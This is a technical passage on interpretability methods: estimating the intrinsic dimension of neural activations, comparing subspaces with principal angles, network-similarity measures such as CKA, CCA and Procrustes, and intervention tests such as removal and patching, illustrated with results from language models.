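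Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran this test with 5,000 points and found that both TwoNN and the MLE fall further below the true value as the dimension rises. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test on 15,000 points from a 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud, where the MLE was again much too low. Of two other estimators, one was too low and the other too high in very small neighbourhoods, which is one reason the paper's main experiments use 1,000 neighbours. On real language models, the three methods gave different values but agreed on how dimension varies from layer to layer.

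Noise raises the estimate because it spreads points slightly in every direction. It most distorts the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours.

Chun and colleagues propose an alternative, the local participation ratio, in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. They compute the participation ratio of the data points within a radius $r$ of a chosen point, then average the results over the chosen points. A small enough piece of a curved surface is nearly flat, so its participation ratio approaches the intrinsic dimension.

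This estimate only works with the correction for sample size, because a small ball contains few points. With 10 points and a true dimension of 10, the uncorrected estimate would be about 5. The corrected formula needs at least four points in each ball, which sets the smallest usable radius.

Recording every input twice and multiplying values from the first recording by values from the second cancels the noise on average, because the noise in the two recordings is independent. In a synthetic test with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.3, the corrected estimate approached the true dimension as the radius shrank, while TwoNN's estimate was far too high and the uncorrected local ratio was too low. On recordings from a macaque's visual cortex, the corrected estimate was again much lower than TwoNN's, but the true dimension of that data is unknown.

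The method's advantage over TwoNN is probably smaller for language models. Running the same text through a model twice normally gives the same activations, so there is no second noisy recording. A paraphrase could serve as the second recording, but that would treat all differences in wording as noise. The method also takes more compute than TwoNN, especially when repeated at many radii.

### A peak in most studies and a dip in another

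Studies of image, protein and language models have repeatedly found that estimated intrinsic dimension rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured six language models on passages from Wikipedia, using about 1,800 token vectors per layer:

| Model | Width | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, MLE | Last layer, MLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
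| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The peaks exclude the embedding layer, where the MLE gave inflated values. The TwoNN peaks are similar across models, although the widest models have almost three times as many dimensions as the narrowest. With 1,800 independent points, random error in a value of 20 would be about 0.5, so most of the differences between models are small but not negligible. However, tokens from the same passage are not independent, and a sample this small also makes high intrinsic dimensions look lower and more alike than they are. Mabrok concludes that the activations occupy only 1–3% of the available dimensions, which fits the measurements, but the percentage could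 rise with more data.

A single average can also hide a wide range of estimates. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) cites estimates for individual tokens in GPT-2's embedding table. Their median is 389, and the middle half range from 2 to 531. The paper also warns about hubs, a few points near the centre of the data that are the nearest neighbours of many others.

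Cheng and colleagues also found a peak in dimension across layers, using the last token of 10,000 separate 20-word texts. In Pythia-6.9B the peak was at layer 13 of 32, and it emerged during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it. The layers near the peak were the best at predicting brain activity in people listening to stories. Across all the models, the rank correlation between a layer's dimension and its success at predicting brain scans was 0.72.

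Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a dip in dimension in the middle layers instead of a peak. They measured Qwen3-8B while it solved school maths problems, and report the same general pattern in four other models. They think the model is compressing the details of the text into abstract rules at this stage. But Cheng and colleagues interpret a peak in the middle layers as a sign of abstraction, so a rise or fall in dimension can't by itself be evidence for abstraction.

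Sampling may explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues took up to 30 consecutive tokens from each of 50 solutions, giving at most 1,500 vectors, and used the MLE with 20 neighbours. All 20 neighbours of a vector could therefore come from the same solution. If the middle layers represent the problem as a whole, vectors from one solution would cluster together there, and the estimate would describe variation within a solution. In Cheng and colleagues' data, every neighbour comes from a different text.

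This can't be the whole explanation, because Mabrok also used every token in each passage and still found a peak. The maths problems and the model-generated text may matter too. Repeating the measurement with one token per solution, or ignoring neighbours from the same solution, would show how much of the dip remains.

### The objection that dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rising half of these curves can't be a rise in intrinsic dimension. Their argument concerns Lipschitz functions, which never stretch the distance between two inputs by more than some fixed factor $L$. Linear maps, ReLU and the usual normalisation steps are all Lipschitz. Standard attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded, so they have to assume this.

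Suppose a layer $f$ stretches distances by at most a factor of $L$, and its inputs have dimension $d$ near $x$, so that the probability of an input within $r$ of $x$ shrinks like $r^d$. Every input within $s/L$ of $x$ produces an output within $s$ of $f(x)$, so the probability of an output within $s$ of $f(x)$ is at least about $(s/L)^d$. Since $L$ is constant, this probability cannot shrink faster than $s^d$, and the output's dimension is at most $d$. A network made of such layers therefore cannot increase the dimension.

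TwoNN, the MLE and Gride are all meant to estimate this pointwise dimension, but their estimates rise through the early layers of ordinary image networks. Schulte and Rügamer still find a rise when they measure each category of image separately. They conclude that the estimates do not reflect even relative changes in the true dimension, since a consistent bias would have preserved the direction of change.

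A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts are countable, and each gives one vector at a given layer and position. If a vector has probability $c > 0$, every ball around it has probability at least $c$, however small the radius $r$. The ratio $\log c/\log r$ tends to zero as $r$ shrinks, so the true intrinsic dimension is zero at every layer.

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for what shapes the curves, using the last tokens of 10,000 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The number of coordinates is 4,096 throughout, so it can't be the cause, and the average cosine similarity between vectors hardly changes. But in the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1 and raises the estimated dimension. For example, distances of 10 and 11 give a dimension of 10.5, and adding 10 to both gives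 20.5. Schulte and Rügamer link this growth to the vectors becoming longer. They also found that the entropy of the covariance spectrum rises and falls much like the estimated dimension, and suggest that both reflect how widely the variance spreads across directions.

### Testing the objection

A linear layer cannot raise the true dimension of the data, but it can raise the estimate, because true dimension is defined in the limit of zero distance and the estimate depends on distances between sampled points. Take 1,000 random points in a two-dimensional strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 wide. Most neighbouring points are much farther apart than the strip's width, so TwoNN gives about 1. A linear layer that stretches the width 10,000 times turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises to about 2. The increase is still informative, because it shows that the layer has amplified variation that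 was negligible at the scale of the sample.

This is also an argument against a test that Schulte and Rügamer propose for future estimators, that their values should never increase from layer to layer. With 1,000 points, a thin enough strip is indistinguishable from a line. Any method that gives 1 for a line and 2 for a square will therefore fail the test when a layer stretches such a strip into a square.

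The Lipschitz argument has another gap when applied to last-token vectors. A layer computes the last token's new vector from the vectors at earlier positions as well as from its old vector. If every prompt ends in a full stop, the last-token embeddings can all be the same point, and the first attention layer then spreads them out according to the rest of the text. The theorem limits only the dimension of all the positions taken together. Only the separate argument from countable prompts covers a single position, but it gives a dimension of zero at every layer, so it can't be used to compare layers.

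Vector length does not convincingly explain the curves. Doubling every vector turns distances of 10 and 11 into 20 and 22, which leaves their ratio and the estimate unchanged. Schulte and Rügamer studied convolutional networks, a common type of image network, and found that vectors tend to get shorter from layer to layer while the estimated dimension rises in the early layers. They attribute the shortening to the falling number of coordinates, but whatever the cause, the estimate can rise without the vectors getting longer.

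Their comparison with entropy is more persuasive. This entropy is the logarithm of the covariance effective rank, which would also rise from about 1 to 2 in the strip example. But two curves that both rise and fall will look alike even if they have different causes, and effective rank and intrinsic dimension can differ widely. On the winding curve at the start of this section, 10,000 points would give an effective rank of about 100 and a TwoNN estimate of about 1. In a real model, Pythia-6.9B, Cheng and colleagues found that the participation ratio generally increased through the layers while the Gride estimate rose and fell. This doesn't contradict Schulte and Rügamer's result for the same model, because the participation ratio gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues than entropy does, but it does limit how far intrinsic dimension can be treated as another eigenvalue summary.

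The estimates are therefore still useful for comparing layers or training checkpoints, if the inputs, the number of points and the neighbourhood size are the same. A higher estimate then means that the activations vary in more directions at that scale. Plotting the estimate against neighbourhood size shows whether the difference holds at other scales, and reporting the effective rank as well shows whether the spectrum already accounts for it.

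Dimension estimates can also help locate layers worth studying by other means. Their correlation with brain activity is an observed result, so it holds whether or not Gride measures a true dimension. However, high dimension alone does not make features good predictors of brain activity. Cheng and colleagues built random features with estimated dimensions above 150, and these predicted brain scans with a correlation of only about 0.04, while language-model layers of lower dimension exceeded 0.1.

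The absolute estimates cannot be treated as properties of a layer. A TwoNN value of 20 does not show that 20 numbers would be enough to store the activations, and as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, intrinsic dimension does not identify what the degrees of freedom are.

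## Comparing two subspaces

How we compare two activation subspaces depends on whether they share a coordinate system. Two concepts in the same layer share one, as do two samples of text run through the same model. Two checkpoints from one training run also share one, at least if they are close together. But if two networks started from different random weights, coordinate 7 in one has no connection with coordinate 7 in the other, so we have to compare how the networks arrange the same inputs.

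### Principal angles

Within one coordinate system, the standard comparison uses principal angles. Take a $p$-dimensional and a $q$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space.

1. Choose an orthonormal basis for each subspace (perpendicular vectors of length 1), and make these vectors the columns of two matrices, $U$ and $V$.
2. Compute $M = U^\top V$, a $p \times q$ table of dot products.
3. Find the singular values of $M$. Each lies between 0 and 1 and is the cosine of one principal angle.

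Two subspaces have as many principal angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on.

For example, in four dimensions, let one plane be the first two coordinate axes and let the other contain (4, 3, 3, 4) and (4, −3, 3, −4). These two vectors are already perpendicular and have length $\sqrt{50}$, so

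$$M = \frac{1}{\sqrt{50}}\begin{pmatrix}4 & 4\\ 3 & -3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.57 & 0.57\\ 0.42 & -0.42\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its singular values are 0.8 and 0.6, which gives principal angles of 36.9° and 53.1°. None of the four entries is the cosine of either angle, because the entries, unlike the singular values, depend on the choice of basis.

Researchers usually reduce the angles to one number. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, use the smallest angle, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the average cosine. The most convenient choice is the average squared cosine,

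$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{\min(p,q)}\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i = \frac{\|U^\top V\|_F^2}{\min(p,q)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries, so no singular values are needed. An overlap of 0 means that the subspaces are perpendicular. With this scaling, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out, an overlap of 1 means that the larger subspace contains the smaller one.

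### What unrelated subspaces score

The chance level of the overlap is easy to derive. Each entry of $M$ is the dot product of two unit vectors. If one of them points in a random direction, its $d$ squared coordinates add up to 1 and none is favoured, so the squared dot product averages $1/d$. The table has $pq$ entries, so their squares add up to $pq/d$ on average. Dividing by the smaller dimension gives

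$$\text{expected overlap} = \frac{\max(p,q)}{d}.$$

For two random subspaces of equal dimension $k$, the average overlap is $k/d$, the form given in *Keep It CALM* (2026). Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space therefore have an overlap of 0.1 on average, as do a single random direction and a 100-dimensional subspace. The two planes in the example have an overlap of 0.5, which is the average for random planes in four dimensions.

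The other summaries have different chance levels:

| Summary | The two example planes | Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 36.9° | about 83° |
| Average angle | 45° | about 87° |
| Average cosine | 0.70 | about 0.05 |
| Average squared cosine | 0.50 | 0.004 |

The smallest angle between two random subspaces shrinks quickly as their dimensions grow, and is only about 54° for two 100-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space. An angle can also look large but be much smaller than chance would typically produce. Two single directions 80° apart in a 4,096-dimensional stream have a cosine of 0.17, about eleven times the typical size for random directions. *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) therefore compares an angle with a low percentile of the angles between a fixed subspace and random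 unit vectors.

Random subspaces are a lenient baseline because real activations lie mostly in a small part of the space. If a layer's activations effectively occupied 200 of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated 10-dimensional subspaces found there would overlap by about 0.05 instead of 0.002. Shuffling the concept labels and recomputing both subspaces gives a stricter baseline, because the shuffled subspaces come from the same small part of the space.

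Kumar and colleagues compared concepts involved in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as the carry and the last digit of the answer, in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. For each concept, they averaged the activations at every value and kept the directions along which these averages differed more than they would with shuffled labels. They counted two concepts as overlapping if the smallest angle between their subspaces was more than 10° below the fifth percentile for 1,000 random pairs of subspaces with the same dimensions. Between 78% and 91% of pairs passed this test.

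Much of this overlap may come from arithmetic itself. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so the average activation for each final digit is a mixture of the averages for the products that end in it. The subspace for the final digit must therefore lie inside the subspace for these products, however the network stores numbers. The smallest angle is also a lenient criterion, because two nine-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have a smallest angle of 0° but an overlap of only 0.11.

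One shared direction can also inflate the average squared cosine when the subspaces are small. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise orthogonal score 0.5, about a thousand times the chance level in 4,096 dimensions. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied several kinds of request that chatbots refuse, including harmful and copyright-infringing ones. They subtracted the activations for prompts that elicit compliance from those for matched prompts that elicit refusal, and represented each kind of request by two leading directions of these differences. The resulting planes overlapped heavily. When they first removed the two directions most correlated with the model's preference for refusing over complying, the overlaps ranged from low to high, so the original similarity mostly reflected a common "refuse or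 comply" signal. Testing whether a shared direction affects behaviour requires an intervention.

The overlap between the leading principal directions of two checkpoints or two data samples can be unstable when eigenvalues near the cut-off are almost equal. Suppose the eigenvalues are 6, 3 and 2.99, and we keep two directions. A tiny change in the data can swap the second and third, which cuts the overlap from 1 to 0.5. It is best to cut the spectrum at a gap, or to check that the result holds for several cut-offs. The angles between the subspaces also don't depend on how much variance lies along each direction, so two samples that span the same plane match perfectly even if one has variances of 6 and 3 and the other has 9 and 0.01.

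### Networks with different coordinates

Suppose a layer stores the same feature twice, along two perpendicular directions. The principal angle between them is 90°, yet the activations along one exactly predict those along the other. Measures for comparing networks measure this agreement between activations, rather than the angle between directions. They take two activation matrices, $X$ with $p$ columns and $Y$ with $q$, whose rows come from the same $N$ inputs in the same order. The formulas below assume both matrices are centred.

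**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** avoids matching coordinates by comparing pairs of inputs. For each network, it builds an $N \times N$ table of similarities between the network's vectors for every pair of inputs, using a dot product, a distance or a correlation, and then correlates the two tables. The original version from neuroscience uses the correlation between two vectors' coordinates. This is a poor choice for the residual stream because it changes when the space rotates, whereas dot products and Euclidean distances don't.

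**Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA)** uses tables of dot products, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. It treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine between the lists. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who introduced it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that this equals

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

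The right-hand side needs only tables the size of the layers, which is much cheaper when there are many inputs.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds the pair of directions, one in each network, along which the activations are most strongly correlated. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This is the same principal-angle calculation, applied to the column spaces of $X$ and $Y$ instead of to subspaces of activation space. Each column has one entry for each of the $N$ inputs, so the columns of both matrices lie in the same $N$-dimensional space. If the columns of $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are orthonormal bases for the two column spaces, the canonical correlations are the singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$.

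**Procrustes distance** is the distance that remains after the best rotation or reflection of one cloud onto the other:

$$\min_{Q}\|XQ-Y\|_F = \sqrt{\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*},$$

where $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. The right-hand side also works for layers of different widths. Unlike CKA, it is a true distance, so two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. Multiplying one network's activations by 10 changes it, however. A common remedy is to scale both matrices to length 1 and use the angle between them, whose cosine is then $\|X^\top Y\|_*$.

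These differences determine which changes each measure can detect. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the transformations that leave each measure unchanged. The last column of the table below gives each measure's value, assuming many inputs, when the four-eigenvalue example from earlier (8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5) is compared with a second network. The second network has the same activations along the first direction, but independent noise of the same variance along the other three.

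| Measure | Unchanged by | Weight of each direction | Score when only the first direction matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with dot products | Rotation, overall scale | Variance squared | 0.98 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, overall scale | Variance squared | 0.98 |
| Procrustes, as a cosine | Rotation, overall scale | Variance | 0.80 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | Any invertible linear map | Equal | 0.25 |

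### The weight of high-variance directions

According to a formula in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024), replacing one principal component with noise lowers CKA by that component's share of the sum of squared eigenvalues. This explains why two networks that agree on one direction out of four have a CKA of 0.98. The three faint directions contribute 1.5 of the total 65.5, so losing all of them lowers CKA by about 0.02.

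Massive activations make this much worse. Delisle and Tan measured a 97% share for GPT-2's top direction, so another network could match only that direction, contain pure noise everywhere else, and still have a CKA of at least 0.999 with GPT-2. A high score between two language models may therefore mean only that both have enormous activations at the first token. The preprocessing described earlier, such as removing the top direction or normalising each token, matters even more here than for a spectrum.

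Cloos and colleagues also tested the measures on recordings from monkeys' brains. They adjusted random data until its similarity to the recordings was close to the maximum. On one dataset, the CKA score came close to 1 even though a classifier still read the animal's task less accurately from the artificial data than from the recordings. The score at which the task became readable ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure, so no single threshold for "similar" works for all of them. On the dataset where they examined which combinations of scores were possible, high Procrustes similarity guaranteed high CKA, but not the reverse.

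CCA has the opposite weakness, because a direction that contains only noise counts as much as the strongest one. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image network from different starting weights and checked whether each layer's best match in another copy was the corresponding layer. With linear CKA, it was 99.3% of the time. With two versions of CCA, the rates were 1.4% and 10.6%, no better than guessing among about ten layers. In transformers, however, all of the measures did better than guessing, and the average squared canonical correlation was among the best.

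A measure can pass this test without comparing everything in a layer. Kornblith and colleagues found that, in the last layer before the classifier's output, the copies shared a subspace of about ten dimensions, which matches the number of image classes. This subspace consisted mainly of the highest-variance directions, and CKA can match layers by these directions alone. CKA may therefore work well for finding corresponding layers but be unsuitable for checking whether two models share useful information in low-variance directions.

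### Too few inputs

The measures also have chance levels. Canonical correlations are cosines of principal angles in a space with one dimension per input, so the earlier formula applies with $N-1$ in place of $d$, where $N$ is the number of inputs and centring removes one dimension. Two unrelated 1,024-dimensional layers would have an average squared correlation of about 0.51 with 2,000 inputs, and normally 1 with 1,025 or fewer. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps has this problem.

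CKA has a milder version of it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for unrelated data with equal variance in every direction, its chance level grows roughly as $d/N$ while $d$ is much smaller than $N$. For uneven spectra, the participation ratio $D$ takes the place of $d$, and if both layers have the same $D$, the chance level is about

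$$\frac{D}{N+D}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.03 for layers with a participation ratio of 30 and 0.23 for layers with a participation ratio of 300. It comes from the products of each input with itself, which also bias the participation ratio. Leaving these products out gives a debiased CKA, which *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends. Using more inputs also reduces the bias. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models stabilized at about 10,000 images.

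Gröger and colleagues propose a correction for any of these measures. They shuffle the rows of one matrix, which destroys the pairing between inputs, and recompute the score 200 times. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores and $s$ is the original score, the corrected score is $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. Many papers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the best match. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 chances for a high score, so each shuffle must also use the maximum score over all layer pairs.

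The correction changes the well-known result that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable, which had suggested that they converge on the same representation of the world. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of models with 1,024 captioned images. After correction, the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. It stayed near 0.85 for the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours of each input. The overlap expected by chance is only about 1% here, regardless of the layer's width. A correlation of 0.45 is still consistent with some overall convergence, but there is much stronger evidence that the same inputs are close together in both models.

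### The same features, packed differently

Even with unlimited data and no massive activations, these measures can give a low score to two networks that represent exactly the same features. In the toy model of superposition, five sparse features can share two dimensions by forming a pentagon. If one network arranges them around the pentagon in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, and the features are independent and equally strong, the linear CKA between the networks is exactly 0. Features that are neighbours in one network are far apart in the other, and the agreements and disagreements between the two arrangements cancel.

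Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, work out the general case. Let both networks store the same $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, with $m < n$. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Write $G_{ij}$ for the dot product between the directions of features $i$ and $j$ in the first network, and $G'_{ij}$ for the same in the second. If two inputs have feature strengths $f$ and $g$, the dot product of their activations in the first network is $f^\top G g$. CKA compares these dot products over all pairs of inputs. With many inputs, the feature strengths average out and leave

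$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{ij}G_{ij}G'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}G_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}G_{ij}'^{\,2}}}.$$

The score therefore depends both on which features the networks share and on how each network packs its features. RSA with dot products has the same limitation.

Now suppose that each network chooses its feature directions at random, independently of the other, and that every direction has length 1. The $n$ diagonal entries are 1 in both tables, so they add $n$ to the numerator and $n$ to each sum in the denominator. Each of the $n(n-1)$ other entries is the dot product of two random directions in $m$ dimensions, with an average square of $1/m$. These entries add $n(n-1)/m$ to each sum in the denominator. They add nothing to the numerator on average, because their products are as often negative as positive. The result is

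$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{n}{n+n(n-1)/m} = \frac{m}{m+n-1},$$

which is close to $m/n$ when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Two networks that hold the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons therefore score about 0.09. Liu and colleagues draw every entry of the projection from a normal distribution, so the directions vary slightly in length, and get $100/1101$, which is also 0.09.

Their simulations with 1,000 features matched the prediction. The low score doesn't mean that information has been lost. According to compressed sensing theory, a suitable decoder can recover $n$ features from roughly $k\ln(n/k)$ neurons, up to a constant factor, if only $k$ features are active at once. For eight active features out of 1,000, $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 39. When Liu and colleagues trained SAEs on the simulated activations and compared the recovered features instead, most of the missing similarity returned.

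Differences in how tightly networks pack their features can reverse a CKA ranking. Suppose network A holds 1,000 features in 450 dimensions, network B holds the same 1,000 features in 150 dimensions, and network C has 450 dimensions and shares only 700 of its 1,000 features with A. Extending the calculation above gives a CKA of 0.20 between A and B and 0.22 between A and C. A and C score higher despite sharing fewer features because C packs its features less tightly than B does. Liu and colleagues found this reversal in simulations with similar settings, so a difference in CKA between two pairs of networks is not reliable evidence about which pair shares more features.

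The evidence from real networks is weaker. Liu and colleagues compared layers of DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained image encoders, on 50,000 photographs. They used linear regression, not CKA, to predict one layer's activations from either another layer's activations or that other layer's SAE features. The SAE features gave better predictions for most pairs of layers. But they trained each SAE on both layers, partly to reconstruct each layer from the other's features. A nonlinear encoder trained for this prediction, with twice as many outputs as the layer has neurons, could beat a linear fit even without superposition. The paper's abstract also mentions language models, but its experiments cover only image encoders.

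The assumption of independent random directions is also doubtful for trained networks. Features that often occur together may be arranged similarly in any network trained on similar data, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such correlations. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between copies of an image network approached 1 as the layers became wider, which independent packing would allow only if there were far more dimensions than features. The copies may pack their features alike, or a few strong directions may dominate the score, as they did in the layer with ten shared dimensions. CKA alone can't distinguish these explanations. The value of 0.09 therefore shows how low the score can be for identical features, but it doesn't predict the score for two language models.

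## Testing whether the network uses a subspace

A later layer can depend on a direction with little variance, as explained in the first section, and it can also ignore one with a lot. Suppose a later layer computes $y = 0\cdot x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ has variance 6 and $x_2$ has variance 0.06. Then $x_1$ has 99% of the total variance but no effect on $y$, whose variance of $100\times 0.06 = 6$ comes entirely from $x_2$.

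Trained networks contain many activation directions that have no effect on the output. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so its output matrix sends at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron space to zero. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that changing the neurons' activations within these dimensions cannot affect the model's output. A covariance spectrum of the same neurons does not distinguish these dimensions from the others.

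Classifiers have the same limitation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a language model in which a linear classifier can detect the moral framing of a text, but the classifier's direction has no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. Testing whether a network uses a subspace therefore requires changing the activation and observing the output.

### Removing, keeping and patching

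Let the columns of $U$ be an orthonormal basis for the subspace and $\mu$ the mean activation. There are three standard interventions:

$$x_{\text{removed}} = x - UU^\top(x-\mu),$$

$$x_{\text{kept}} = \mu + UU^\top(x-\mu),$$

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_b + UU^\top(x_s-x_b).$$

Removal sets the part of the activation inside the subspace to its average for every input, which tests whether the network needs the variation there. Keeping sets the part outside the subspace to its average instead, which tests whether the variation inside is enough. Patching runs the network on a base input $x_b$ but replaces the part of the activation inside the subspace with the one from a source input $x_s$. For example, if the base is "The Colosseum is in", the source is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the patched model answers "Paris", the patch has transferred something that determines the city.

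Removal should use the centred activation. In the six-point cloud from the first section, the faint direction (1, −1, 0), scaled to length 1, has a mean of 2.12 and a standard deviation of 0.24. The uncentred formula $x - UU^\top x$ sets the value along it to zero, almost nine standard deviations from the mean. A change in the output could then come from this unnatural value rather than the lost information. Makelov and colleagues use the uncentred formula, but they do so to imitate an edit to the model's weights.

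The result also depends on how the output is measured. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, so it can miss a patch that moves the model halfway from one answer to the other. The logit difference, which is the difference between the two answers' scores before the softmax, would show that shift. Makelov and colleagues prefer it because several parts of a network often contribute to the same signal. For example, three parts that each shift the difference by half would together reverse the answer.

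### Controls for the size of the change

Any large enough disturbance will damage a network, so we need to compare the effect of removing the subspace with the effect of removing random ones. The random subspaces can have either the same dimension or the same total variance as the original. Matching the variance matches the size of the disturbance, because removing a subspace moves the activations by an average squared distance equal to the variance inside it.

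A control subspace that matches the tested subspace in dimension can hold a very different share of the variance. A random 10-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional layer holds about 0.5% of the variance on average. If the top ten principal directions hold half of it, removing ten random directions changes the activations much less. Matching the variance would take about 1,024 random dimensions. No control can match both dimension and variance here, because no other ten-dimensional subspace holds as much variance as the top ten principal directions. For a subspace chosen in some other way, such as one that separates two concepts, random subspaces drawn from among the leading principal directions can often match both.

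### Removing the highest-variance directions

Li and colleagues ran the test mentioned earlier on six language models, including Pythia-1B. The test uses SciQ, a set of science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing would score 25%.

| Directions | Pythia-1B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.8% | 97.0% |
| Top 10 removed | 84.9% | 96.6% |
| Top 50 removed | 83.5% | 97.0% |
| Only top 10 kept | 22.5% | 15.5% |
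| Only top 50 kept | 31.8% | 30.8% |

In all six models, removing the top 10 or 50 directions changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the models don't need these directions to answer SciQ questions. The lack of a random control hardly matters, because removing a random subspace could not have done much less damage.

The results for keeping only the top directions are harder to interpret. The Pythia-1B test kept only 10 of 2,048 directions, and ten from elsewhere in the spectrum might have done just as badly. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the top ten are especially uninformative or ten dimensions are too few. OLMo-2-7B's 15.5% is well below chance, so the truncated model's answers aren't random. The model may be biased towards certain answers, such as common words, whatever the question.

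In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing the top 50 directions hardly changes accuracy on SciQ. This contradicts their conclusion that the models need the full spectrum, at least for that task. The experiment instead supports the conclusion that measuring only the top 50 directions would miss almost everything the task requires.

The top directions may still be useful. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which of four answers scores highest, so a direction that raises or lowers all four scores by the same amount has no effect on it. The same direction could matter a great deal for predicting ordinary text, and measuring the model's loss on such text after removing the direction would test this. The paper also doesn't specify the layer where the directions were removed. After a removal in a middle layer, later layers might recover the lost information from other directions, but after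 the last layer only the normalisation and the unembedding remain.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

Patching is more specific than removal, but it can succeed in a subspace that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as $0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. They call $h_1$ disconnected because it varies but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ dormant because it would affect the output but is zero for every input.

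We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 3 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the disconnected and dormant values. The two hidden vectors, (5, 0, 5) and (3, 0, 3), differ by $\sqrt2$ along this direction, so the patch adds (1, 1, 0) and the hidden vector becomes (4, 1, 3). The output is $2\times1+3=5$, the same as for an input of 5. But $h_3$, the only value that normally transmits the input, is still 3. The output changed because the difference in the disconnected value caused the patch to activate the dormant one.

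They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier work had found that it contributes almost nothing to the task.

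Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction carrying this signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the desired effect. They searched separately in the MLP's neurons and in the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the average percentage drop in the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. At 100% the average difference is zero, and above 100% the wrong name tends to have the higher logit.

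| What they patched | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only its readable part | 14% | 128% |
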